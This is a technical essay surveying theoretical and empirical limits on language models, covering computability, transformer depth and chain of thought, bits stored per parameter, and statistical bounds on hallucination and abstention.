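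Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the negative result by proving that there is a single truth about which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. No program can compute this truth, since such a program would make no errors about it. They then prove that even for this truth, and for any fixed probability distribution over questions, there is a learner whose chance of error falls as low as one likes with enough training data. The learner only memorises its training data, which is enough because questions above a certain length are rare and there are finitely many shorter ones, so a large enough sample contains nearly all the questions that people will ask.

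The result requires all the training answers to be correct and the training questions to come from the same distribution as the later ones. For the halting problem, someone would have to supply the correct answers, which no program can produce in general. The amount of data required is also impossible in practice. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula gives more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues use the memoriser only as a step in a proof, and accept that the amount of data has to be huge without assumptions about language.

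Suzuki and colleagues show that a proof of infinitely many errors does not imply a noticeable error rate. This is compatible with the result of Bienvenu and colleagues, who let the programs grow longer without end. A finite table cannot keep up with such a sequence, but it can cover nearly all of a fixed distribution. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the errors that matter in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit established by the diagonal argument. That seems right for the questions people usually ask, though their proof does not show how much improving the data or algorithms could realistically help.

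None of these theorems predicts diminishing returns. They contain no term for parameters, training tokens or compute, and they apply equally to every computer program, whatever its size. They therefore cannot explain why each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, or predict the model size at which the curve will flatten. Undecidable problems could raise the level at which the loss settles, but probably not by much, since they rarely come up in ordinary text.

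### How much a transformer can do in one pass

Limits on computation per token are more specific to language models. A transformer with 100 layers processes every token in 100 successive stages. It works on all positions of the input at once, so a longer input gets more computation in total, but not more stages. This fixed number of stages is a problem for tasks in which each step needs the result of the step before.

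Suppose a prompt lists each person's mother and each mother's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model must find that John's mother is Helen, and then that Helen is a doctor. Mathematicians call this function composition. In a single attention layer, the position that must produce the answer collects information from all the other tokens at once. It collects the information about professions before it has the name Helen, so that information must cover every possible mother.

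Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, calculated how much information this takes. With four mothers and four professions, there are 4^4 = 256 possible assignments, which take 8 bits to tell apart. If the layer could pass on only 7 bits about professions, it would have only 128 possible messages, so at least two assignments would produce the same one. The layer would then give the wrong answer for one of those assignments whenever the question was about a mother whose profession differed between them.

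In general, n mothers and n professions require n log2 n bits. A layer with H attention heads, each of which outputs d numbers with p bits apiece, can pass on at most H(d+1)p bits. The extra number per head is the sum by which the layer divides to make its attention weights add up to one. The layer must therefore fail on some questions when

n log2 n > H(d+1)p

A layer the size of those in GPT-3, with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, can pass on about 198,000 bits. The inequality then holds for more than about 14,000 mothers. With 20,000 mothers, the layer gets at least 10 percent of questions wrong, averaged over all possible assignments. The proof relies on no conjecture, but it covers only one layer. A second layer can look up Helen's profession after the first has found her name. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper models share the weakness, but their inequality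 does not prove this.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the method to any fixed number of layers. In their task, the output of each function becomes part of the input of the next. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. Language models attend only to earlier tokens, so a model reading that function cannot yet have computed the value to put into it. A model with L layers fails on a chain of L functions unless it is wide enough for the length of the prompt.

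This result also relies on no unproven conjectures, but the sizes chosen in its proof require a prompt of more than 10^96 tokens, even for two layers with one head, one dimension and one bit of precision. Models could fail on far shorter prompts, since the proof does not determine the shortest prompt that causes a failure. The task is also more complicated than a plain chain of lookups, because each function takes an additional argument from the question. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that whether a similar bound holds for plain chains appears to be open, unless one restricts the patterns that attention may use.

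### The class TC0 and an unproved conjecture

Circuit complexity gives a more general limit. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1.

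Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) review the evidence in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the precision of their numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits. Attention needs MAJORITY gates because it averages over many tokens. If the number of bits is fixed, transformers can solve only problems in AC0, the class without such gates, which excludes even taking a majority vote over a long input.

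Making the model wider does not remove the limit. *LED* (2026) notes that the limit still holds when width grows polynomially with input length. Scaling helps here only if it adds layers or, as described below, intermediate text.

How much this limit matters in practice depends on which problems lie outside TC0. A likely example is keeping track of five cups through a long series of shuffles. This task is complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n, so if TC0 contained it, TC0 would contain all of NC1. Most researchers believe that it does not, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. Peng and colleagues argue that transformers with any fixed number of layers cannot perform several basic operations used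 in multi-step reasoning, but their argument also relies on a conjecture, this one about memory, which they compare to P ≠ NP.

The depth a task requires can grow slowly as the input gets longer. Shuffles can be combined in pairs, and the results combined in pairs again, so 1,000 shuffles take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. A network whose number of layers grew with the logarithm of the input length could use this shortcut. For other tasks, such as running an arbitrary program step by step, nobody knows a comparable shortcut. Predicting a loss curve from these limits would also require knowing how often ordinary text involves a given number of serial steps, which the theorems do not specify.

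### What intermediate text adds

Chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer, lets the model do more serial work without more layers, because each new token passes through all the layers. The model can also read the tokens it has already written. In the example, it can write "John's mother is Helen" and then look up Helen. With the cups, it can write their order after every shuffle.

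Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much this adds. The results assume numbers whose precision grows with log n. Those for n tokens and for polynomially many tokens also assume an idealised form of attention, split evenly among the highest-scoring tokens.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems that some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
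| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All that a Turing machine solves in time proportional to n, and none that needs much more than n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | All that any program can solve |

A few steps add little because a circuit can check all the possible intermediate texts in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) explains this for a constant number of steps. With a vocabulary of two symbols, 10 steps allow 1,024 texts, about one for each token in a 1,000-token input. With 1,000 steps there are about 10^301 texts, too many for a circuit to check this way.

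With more steps, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step of the machine. It has to reconstruct the machine's tape from these tokens. To do this, it adds up all the earlier head movements to find the current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads which symbol the machine wrote then.

The simulations in both directions also give a lower bound on the number of tokens. If a task takes a Turing machine t steps, a number of tokens proportional to t is enough. A Turing machine can simulate r tokens of chain of thought in roughly r² steps if r is at least the length of the input, so a long task needs at least about the square root of t tokens. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a task of 10^12 steps needs between a million and a trillion tokens. For particular problems the bounds can be closer. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite work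 by Bavandpour and colleagues that derives the minimum number of steps for standard algorithmic problems, and Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs many more intermediate tokens for a long cascade of compositions than for a single composition.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that allowing enough extra steps always makes more problems solvable. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps, where n is the input length, and any ε above zero, some problem is solvable with r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with a number proportional to r(n). For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.1 steps, but no transformer of any fixed size can solve them in a constant times n steps.

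The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, the classical result that Turing machines can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. Simulating transformers with Turing machines, and Turing machines with transformers, loses some efficiency in each direction, so the theorem alone separates only t steps from t^9. Le and colleagues get a finer separation by padding the input with meaningless symbols. If transformers could solve the same problems in n steps as in n^1.1 steps, padding would show the same for n^1.1 and n^1.2, and so on up to n^9, which contradicts the separation of t from t^9.

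Even without a conjecture about TC0, the same simulations imply that a fixed transformer that answers without intermediate text cannot solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly n² steps, and some of these problems need n³. The hierarchy theorem guarantees that such hard problems exist but does not identify which useful ones are among them. The conjecture is needed only to prove that the transformer cannot solve a particular familiar task, such as following the cups.

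The unlimited row of the table idealises real models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that models computing with 16-bit numbers have fixed precision, and that fixed-precision transformers cannot imitate every Turing machine. The context window also limits how much intermediate text a model can use at once. At one token per step, a window of 256,000 tokens holds at most 256,000 steps, minus the length of the question. The theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

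Within those bounds, a model can overcome the fixed-depth limit by generating intermediate text, but this takes more inference compute. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so once the text is long, ten times as many steps require roughly a hundred times as many attention operations.

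## How much information a model of fixed size can hold

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model derive an answer, but no model can derive a fact such as a stranger's date of birth. Unless the input supplies the date, the model must have stored it in its parameters during training. A model has a finite number of parameters, each with a finite number of bits, so it can hold only a finite amount of information. Unlike the computability limits, this limit rises with the size of the model, so it could help explain diminishing returns.

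### Measuring storage in bits

Natural text is a poor test of how much a model has stored, because the model can guess much of it. Researchers therefore measure storage with made-up data whose information content they know. Suppose an answer is one of 1,024 equally likely options, so identifying it takes 10 bits. If a trained model gives the right option a probability of one quarter, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has stored 8 bits of information about the answer.

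Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models can hold by using biographies of invented people. They drew each name from 160 million possibilities and added a gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. These six attributes carry 47.6 bits per person. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and added up the loss on the facts, leaving out the predictable wording around them.

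When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the biographies of about 3.8 million people. Depth and width made little difference. With only 100 exposures per fact, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

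Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity using random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. They trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of strings until the total information stored stopped rising. It levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. At 32-bit precision the average was 3.83, so doubling the precision added only 9 percent.

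The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. Every token in a random string counts towards the total, whereas a biography model also has to learn English sentences and link each name to its facts, and only the facts count. The amount of training also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so the model saw each string about 128,000 times in a set of 16,000, but only about 256 times in a set of 8 million. With the 8 million strings, the model they examined stored roughly 55 percent as much as it did with most of the smaller sets.

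Newer estimates still differ. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the rest of the model stays fixed, and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Its results also depended heavily on the set-up. An adapter on a randomly initialised model stored 0.71 bits per parameter, but 3.23 when training could also adjust a single number that scaled the model's output.

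All these figures are amounts that training achieved, so the true maximum could be higher. In most of the studies, storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead measures the smallest width at which a model memorises its data perfectly. Over the range it tested, this width grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data. That pattern cannot continue if every item carries new information, because the number of bits to store then grows in proportion to the number of items.

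### Experts and low precision

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li built one with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8 percent of its parameters for any one token. After 1,000 exposures, it still stored about 1.5 bits per parameter, counting all its parameters, which was 1.3 times less than an ordinary model. If storage depended on the parameters in use, it would have fallen about elevenfold. In *MoRE* (2026), models with more stored parameters likewise memorised more entries of an artificial phone book for the same computation per token. Adding experts can therefore increase how much a model stores without increasing the computation per token.

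Developers also shrink models by rounding the parameters to fewer bits, a process known as quantization. Rounding trained models to 8 bits cost Allen-Zhu and Li almost nothing, while rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, instead trained models at low precision from the start, again on invented biographies. These are their results for models of about 25 million parameters, using a training schedule that lowers the learning rate only near the end:

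| Precision of each parameter | Bits of fact stored per parameter | Bits of fact stored per bit of precision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.64 | 0.10 |
| 8 bits | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| 4 bits | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 3 bits | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Three values (1.58 bits) | 0.41 | 0.26 |

A 4-bit model holds less information per parameter than a 16-bit one, but about three times as much per gigabyte. The last column is approximate because the input and output layers had 4-bit parameters in all the low-precision models. Rounding the parameters after training did far worse on the same task. At 4 bits, the methods tested kept at most 0.17 bits of information per parameter, and below 4 bits they kept nothing measurable.

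### More text than room

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens of text. The irreducible loss in the original Chinchilla fit is 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits, so that text carries about 37 trillion bits that no general knowledge of language could predict. This is about 18 times what the trillion-parameter model can hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it is still 10 times what that model can hold and over 1,200 times what the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can hold.

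The model therefore cannot store all of its training text, but it does not need to, because a repeated passage has to be stored only once. Much of the unpredictable information is a writer's choice between equally good phrasings, and storing those choices would not help the model predict new text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on a small amount of web text, the models memorised individual passages. Once the amount of text exceeded the models' capacity, they stored less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better, apparently because patterns shared between passages take less room than the passages themselves.

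It is unclear how much room a large model has left for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. On that estimate, a trillion-parameter model could hold over 140 times as much and would run out of room only for much more obscure material. But *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room left for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because training discourages pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity. Neither claim is based on a measurement of how a large model divides its storage.

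### Which facts go first

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the fewest errors possible when a memory is too small for its contents. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply it to a model that has seen M facts, each with K equally likely answers, and has B bits to store them. Perfect recall takes log2 K bits per fact. With ten possible answers this is 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. If there is less room, the share of errors D on these facts must satisfy

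log2 K − h(D) − D log2(K − 1) ≤ B/M

where h(D) is the number of bits it takes, on average, to record whether an answer is wrong. The two subtracted terms are the information that the memory saves by tolerating errors: which answers are wrong, and what the right ones are.

Suppose each fact has ten possible answers and a model has the capacity to store half of the facts. If it stores half of them exactly and guesses the rest, it gets 45 percent wrong. The best possible code spreads the capacity over all the facts and gets only 26 percent wrong, but it has to encode many facts jointly, and training may not find it.

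Facts differ in how often they come up, although Wang and colleagues assume that all questions are equally common. Each bit a model stores about a fact lowers the training loss by one bit every time the fact comes up. A bit stored about a fact that comes up 1,000 times in the training text therefore lowers the total loss 100 times as much as a bit about one that comes up ten times. When a model can't hold every fact, leaving out the rarest ones first gives the lowest loss, and the long-tail theory assumes this order.

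A fact that answers several questions takes priority over an isolated one, because the model can store it once and derive the answers from it. Priority also depends on how often a fact appears in the training text, so a model can drop a fact that users often ask about if few documents mention it.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) looked for this pattern by asking 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token.

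The fit is probably tighter than it should be, because Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which removes evidence against the trend. The straight line also depends on his choice of questions. Accuracy at each level follows an S-curve, and seven evenly spread S-curves average to a nearly straight line. Still, the finding that obscure facts require larger models is what one would expect from the storage argument.

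### The Kolmogorov complexity argument

Mohsin and colleagues argue that language models must invent facts because their storage is finite. Their Lemma 1 measures a model's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The lemma states that for any model h with finite complexity c and any error level, there is some true function f for which h's error exceeds that level on at least one input.

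The proof is by counting. There are fewer than 2^(c+1) programs of at most c bits, but 2^1000 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to 1,000 questions. If c is 100, nearly all of these assignments are too complex for the model to reproduce exactly.

The count is correct, but the lemma as stated follows without it and does not depend on capacity. Even if the model has unlimited storage, one can choose f by reversing one of the model's answers, as in the diagonal argument.

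Excess complexity also doesn't imply frequent errors. If we reverse one randomly chosen answer among a model's answers to a billion yes-or-no questions, specifying which one we reversed takes about 30 bits. The result can therefore be up to about 30 bits more complex than the model while differing from it on only one question in a billion. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that a sufficiently complex f makes the expected error arbitrarily large. This is impossible for yes-or-no questions, because even when the correct answers are random, any model is right half the time on average, however complex f is.

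Rate-distortion theory gives a minimum error rate that depends on the size of the model. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions with random answers, a 900-bit memory must get at least 1.3 percent wrong on average, a 500-bit memory at least 11 percent, and a 100-bit memory at least 32 percent. These limits assume random answers and equally common questions, so they do not determine how often a model answers people's factual questions incorrectly.

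### The width of the output layer

A language model's width also limits what its output layer can represent. This layer computes a score for each token in the vocabulary as a weighted sum of D numbers, where D is the model's width. In a table of all the scores, with a row for every context and a column for every token, each column is a weighted sum of the same D columns, so the table has rank at most D. If the log-probabilities of real text form a table of much higher rank, the model can't match them exactly, whatever its parameters. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, and a similar argument about rank applies to the embeddings used for search.

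Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a width of 2 is enough to give the most probable token the right probability, however large the vocabulary. If the tokens' weights are at different points on a circle, a list of numbers that points towards one of them gives that token the highest score. But a narrow model can't set all the other probabilities independently.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) measured the bottleneck's practical effect by attaching output layers of limited rank to trained models. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Large models now commonly have widths of several thousand, so the bottleneck probably does little to limit what they can express.

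Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer still slows training. The loss implies a desired change to each of the V scores, but the output layer passes only D numbers back to the rest of the network. In five families of models, 95 to 99 percent of this signal, measured by its size, was lost in the output layer. They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth as much text. Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average benchmark score, but only by 0.55 points. The experiment stopped at 4,096, so it doesn't show whether wider models would benefit.

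### Telling a shortage of capacity from a shortage of exposures

A model may fail to recall a fact because it has no room for it or because it has not seen the fact often enough. In both cases, rare facts fail first and larger models do better, so neither pattern identifies the cause. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter at every size, so a model with twice the parameters stored twice as much.

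Changing one thing at a time is more informative:

| Change | If capacity is short | If exposures are short |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same facts more often | Recall hardly improves | Recall improves |
| Remove other facts, keeping exposures per remaining fact constant | Recall of the rest improves | Recall of the rest hardly changes |
| Add new facts with enough exposures | Total storage stays level | Total storage rises |

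Wang and colleagues taught invented facts to an 8-billion-parameter model through adapters. Recall worsened as they added facts, and larger adapters could take more facts before recall declined. This suggests that capacity was the limit, provided the model still saw each fact enough times as the number of facts grew. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which removing some of the training data helped a model use its limited capacity better.

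An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows how easily too little training can be mistaken for too little capacity. They mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people. With 100 exposures to each useful biography, the model stored 20 times less of the useful material than it did without the extra text. The extra text took up little capacity, because each of the other people appeared 0.2 times or less on average and the model learned almost nothing about them. With 1,000 exposures, the shortfall shrank to a factor of 1.3, which shows that the model had room for the useful facts but was learning them more slowly. Even at 100 exposures, putting a special token in front of each useful biography cut the shortfall from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

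Unstable training can also make a model appear to have reached its capacity. In Paudel and Sheshappanavar's models with three-valued parameters, tripling the number of people reduced the total amount stored. Measurements during training showed that the models had stored more at first, then lost most of it while the learning rate passed through a harmful range. Passing through that range faster raised final storage from 0.16 to 0.41 bits per parameter.

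Outsiders can't rerun the training of released models, but Li compared 100 open models released at different dates. Among models of the same size, accuracy on his questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had become more compact as fast as the skills measured by ordinary benchmarks, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Developers were training models of a given size on increasing amounts of text, so the lack of progress suggests that the models lacked the capacity to store more facts. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the additional text repeated the obscure facts Li asked about.

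## How many examples rare facts require

Even a model with enough capacity to store a fact has to see it in training, unless the fact follows from a rule. A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts "systematic" and facts that follow from no rule, such as birthdays, "arbitrary". How much text a model needs to learn arbitrary facts depends on how often they appear, and many appear very rarely.

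### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the other 999 do not include that person. Comparing the next mention from the same source with all 1,000 instead of 999 makes little difference, so it has about a 20 percent chance of being about someone new.

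The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of examples, n. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact from a source is one the training text did not contain. For facts with frequencies p, the expected missing mass after n examples is the sum of p(1 - p)^n, the same as the error of Hutter's memorising learner. The expected value of the estimate is the sum of p(1 - p)^(n-1), which is almost identical.

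The estimate is a share of mentions rather than a share of people. If the other 800 mentions concern 100 famous people, two thirds of all the people mentioned appear only once, but they account for 20 percent of the mentions.

The missing mass, like the error of Hutter's learner, shrinks slowly when frequencies have a long tail. In the earlier example, where a is one third, the share of known facts that appear exactly once approaches 75 percent as the text grows, because the added text keeps introducing new rare facts.

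### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala use the missing mass to derive a minimum rate of false statements. They consider a model that is trained on independent examples, all of them true, and then generates statements without a prompt. They assume that plausible false statements far outnumber true ones and that the training text gives no clue which unseen statements are true. They also require the model to be calibrated, meaning that if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, the total probability of each group must match how often its statements occur in real text.

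A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would never be wrong. But it would give those birthdays a total probability of 100 percent, although they make up only 80 percent of mentions in new text, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to put about 20 percent of its probability on birthdays it has not seen. It cannot tell a person's correct date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements. With 99 percent confidence,

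false statements ≥ facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where the first three quantities are shares, F is the number of true statements and H is the number of plausible false ones. The third term is negligible for facts such as who ate what, where and when, which have an enormous number of false variants. For birthdays, F/H is 1/364, so the term is 0.82 and the bound is no longer informative. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the result makes errors unavoidable only if the missing mass exceeds this kind of error term.

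Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, obtain a bound that does work for birthdays. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. They test the classifier on an equal mix of valid statements from real text and randomly chosen errors:

- Each error the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/E. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time.
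- If the classifier rejects a fifth of the valid statements, a calibrated model also puts about a fifth of its probability on rejected statements. The valid ones among them have at most 1/E each, so if they are few compared with E, most of that fifth goes to errors.

Adding the two parts gives an error rate of at least about twice the classifier's. Kalai and colleagues then apply this to questions with arbitrary answers, again with 99 percent confidence:

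error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in training. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20 percent and N is 100 million, a perfectly calibrated model must give false answers at least 18.0 percent of the time. The paper also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most 20.1 percent in this case, so the lower bound is nearly exact. With a million examples and the same s, the lower bound falls to 7.7 percent.

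These bounds do not explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published article usually appears many times, in indexes, on web pages and in CVs, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The bounds also do not explain errors in counting letters, which can look like a lack of knowledge but can be fixed with extra computation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spelled the word and counted correctly.

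### Abstaining

A model can avoid errors by admitting ignorance. Suppose it gives the birthdays it knows and answers "I don't know" to the other 20 percent of questions. It makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated by 20 percent, because the training text always gives a date. Subtracting that 20 percent from the bound lowers the minimum error rate to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

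Training a model to predict text favours calibration, because correcting this kind of miscalibration lowers the loss. Later training can make the model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The usual scoring method discourages models from abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 - t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 percent the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80 percent sure would lose one point on average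 by answering and should abstain.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on small models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first used facts about films to train models that predict each word from only the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the error rate staying below the share of facts that appeared once.

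They then trained small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating some examples to make the models miscalibrated. In T5-small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40 percent. Late repetition made GPT-2 models worse, although early repetition cut their false statements by 8 to 10 percent. T5-small did not become much better at answering direct questions, so its output seems to have shifted toward facts it had already learned well. This helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, but not when a user asks about a particular person.

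Abstaining likewise replaces a wrong answer with no answer. It makes a model more trustworthy without reducing the number of examples it needs to learn the fact.

### Testing the sample-size theorem

Theorem 4 of Mohsin and colleagues gives a much larger requirement. It concerns m yes-or-no facts with random, independent answers. To reduce the error to ε on all of them with confidence 1 - d, they claim that a model needs a number of examples of at least the order of

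(m/ε²) log(m/d)

The proof starts from a standard result about how many examples are enough, which may be far more than necessary. To establish a minimum, it would have to show that no learner can succeed with fewer examples, but a simple learner can succeed with fewer.

Suppose that all the examples are correct and each is equally likely to concern any of the m facts. The learner memorises the answers it sees and guesses the rest. After n examples, it has missed any given fact with probability (1 - 1/m)^n, which is close to exp(-n/m). Half of its guesses are wrong, so its average error is exp(-n/m)/2. Setting this equal to ε gives

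n = m ln(1/(2ε))

Seeing every fact takes more examples. After n examples, the expected number of the m facts still missed is m exp(-n/m), which falls to d when n is m ln(m/d). At that point, the learner has seen every fact with probability at least about 1 - d.

For a million facts and d = 0.05, these are the numbers of examples:

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of ε | 3.9 million | 6.2 million |
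| Every fact seen | 17 million | 17 million |
| Formula in Theorem 4, with a constant of 1 | 170 billion | 17 trillion |

The theorem's dependence on ε disproves it. The number of examples it requires grows without limit as ε shrinks, whatever the constant in its formula. But 17 million examples are enough for any ε, because by then the learner has seen every fact and makes no errors. The size of the gap alone does not disprove the theorem, because the theorem does not specify the constant.

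A factor of 1/ε² belongs in problems where the examples contradict one another, which they don't in Theorem 4. If only 51 percent of the mentions of a fact are correct, for example, a learner needs several thousand mentions to identify the majority answer reliably.

The requirement grows at least in proportion to the number of facts, as Mohsin and colleagues argue, but 17 million short sentences would be a tiny part of a modern training set. The requirement is hard to meet in practice because some facts are rarer than others. If a fact accounts for one mention in a billion, a text needs about three billion mentions to have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. One mention may not be enough either, since the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained stored only about half as much after 100 exposures per fact as after 1,000.

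### False statements in the training text

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that errors in the training text set a minimum error rate. If η is the share of false examples, they claim that the expected error rate is at least

η(1 − O(√(d/n)))

where d now stands for the model's capacity and n for the number of examples. As n grows, the bound approaches η, so even unlimited text would not bring the error rate below it. They put η at 2 to 3 percent for web text.

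If the false statements are independent, repetition can correct them. Suppose each mention of a yes-or-no fact is wrong with probability 3 percent, and the model gives the most frequent answer. The model is then wrong 3 percent of the time after one mention, 0.26 percent after three and 0.026 percent after five. More text brings more mentions of each fact, so the error rate falls towards zero instead of towards η.

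Repetition does not help if the errors share a source. If most websites copied the same wrong birthday, a larger training set would contain more copies and make the model more confident in the wrong date. Repetition also does not help with facts that the text mentions only once.

The error rate also depends on how the model chooses its answer. A model that has learned the training frequencies perfectly and picks answers at random in proportion to them will repeat the false ones 3 percent of the time, however much text it has seen. The claimed minimum applies to such a model, but the model can avoid it by always giving the most probable answer. Kalai and colleagues also accept that models reproduce errors from their training text, and note that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

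### How frequency affects recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a fact's frequency in real training data affects whether models answer questions about it correctly. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000. Only a third of the documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, so these counts overstate the number of useful documents.

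"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" tested whether models answer questions about rare facts less accurately because few training documents cover them. A model with 4.8 billion parameters was trained twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. People who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not inherently harder.

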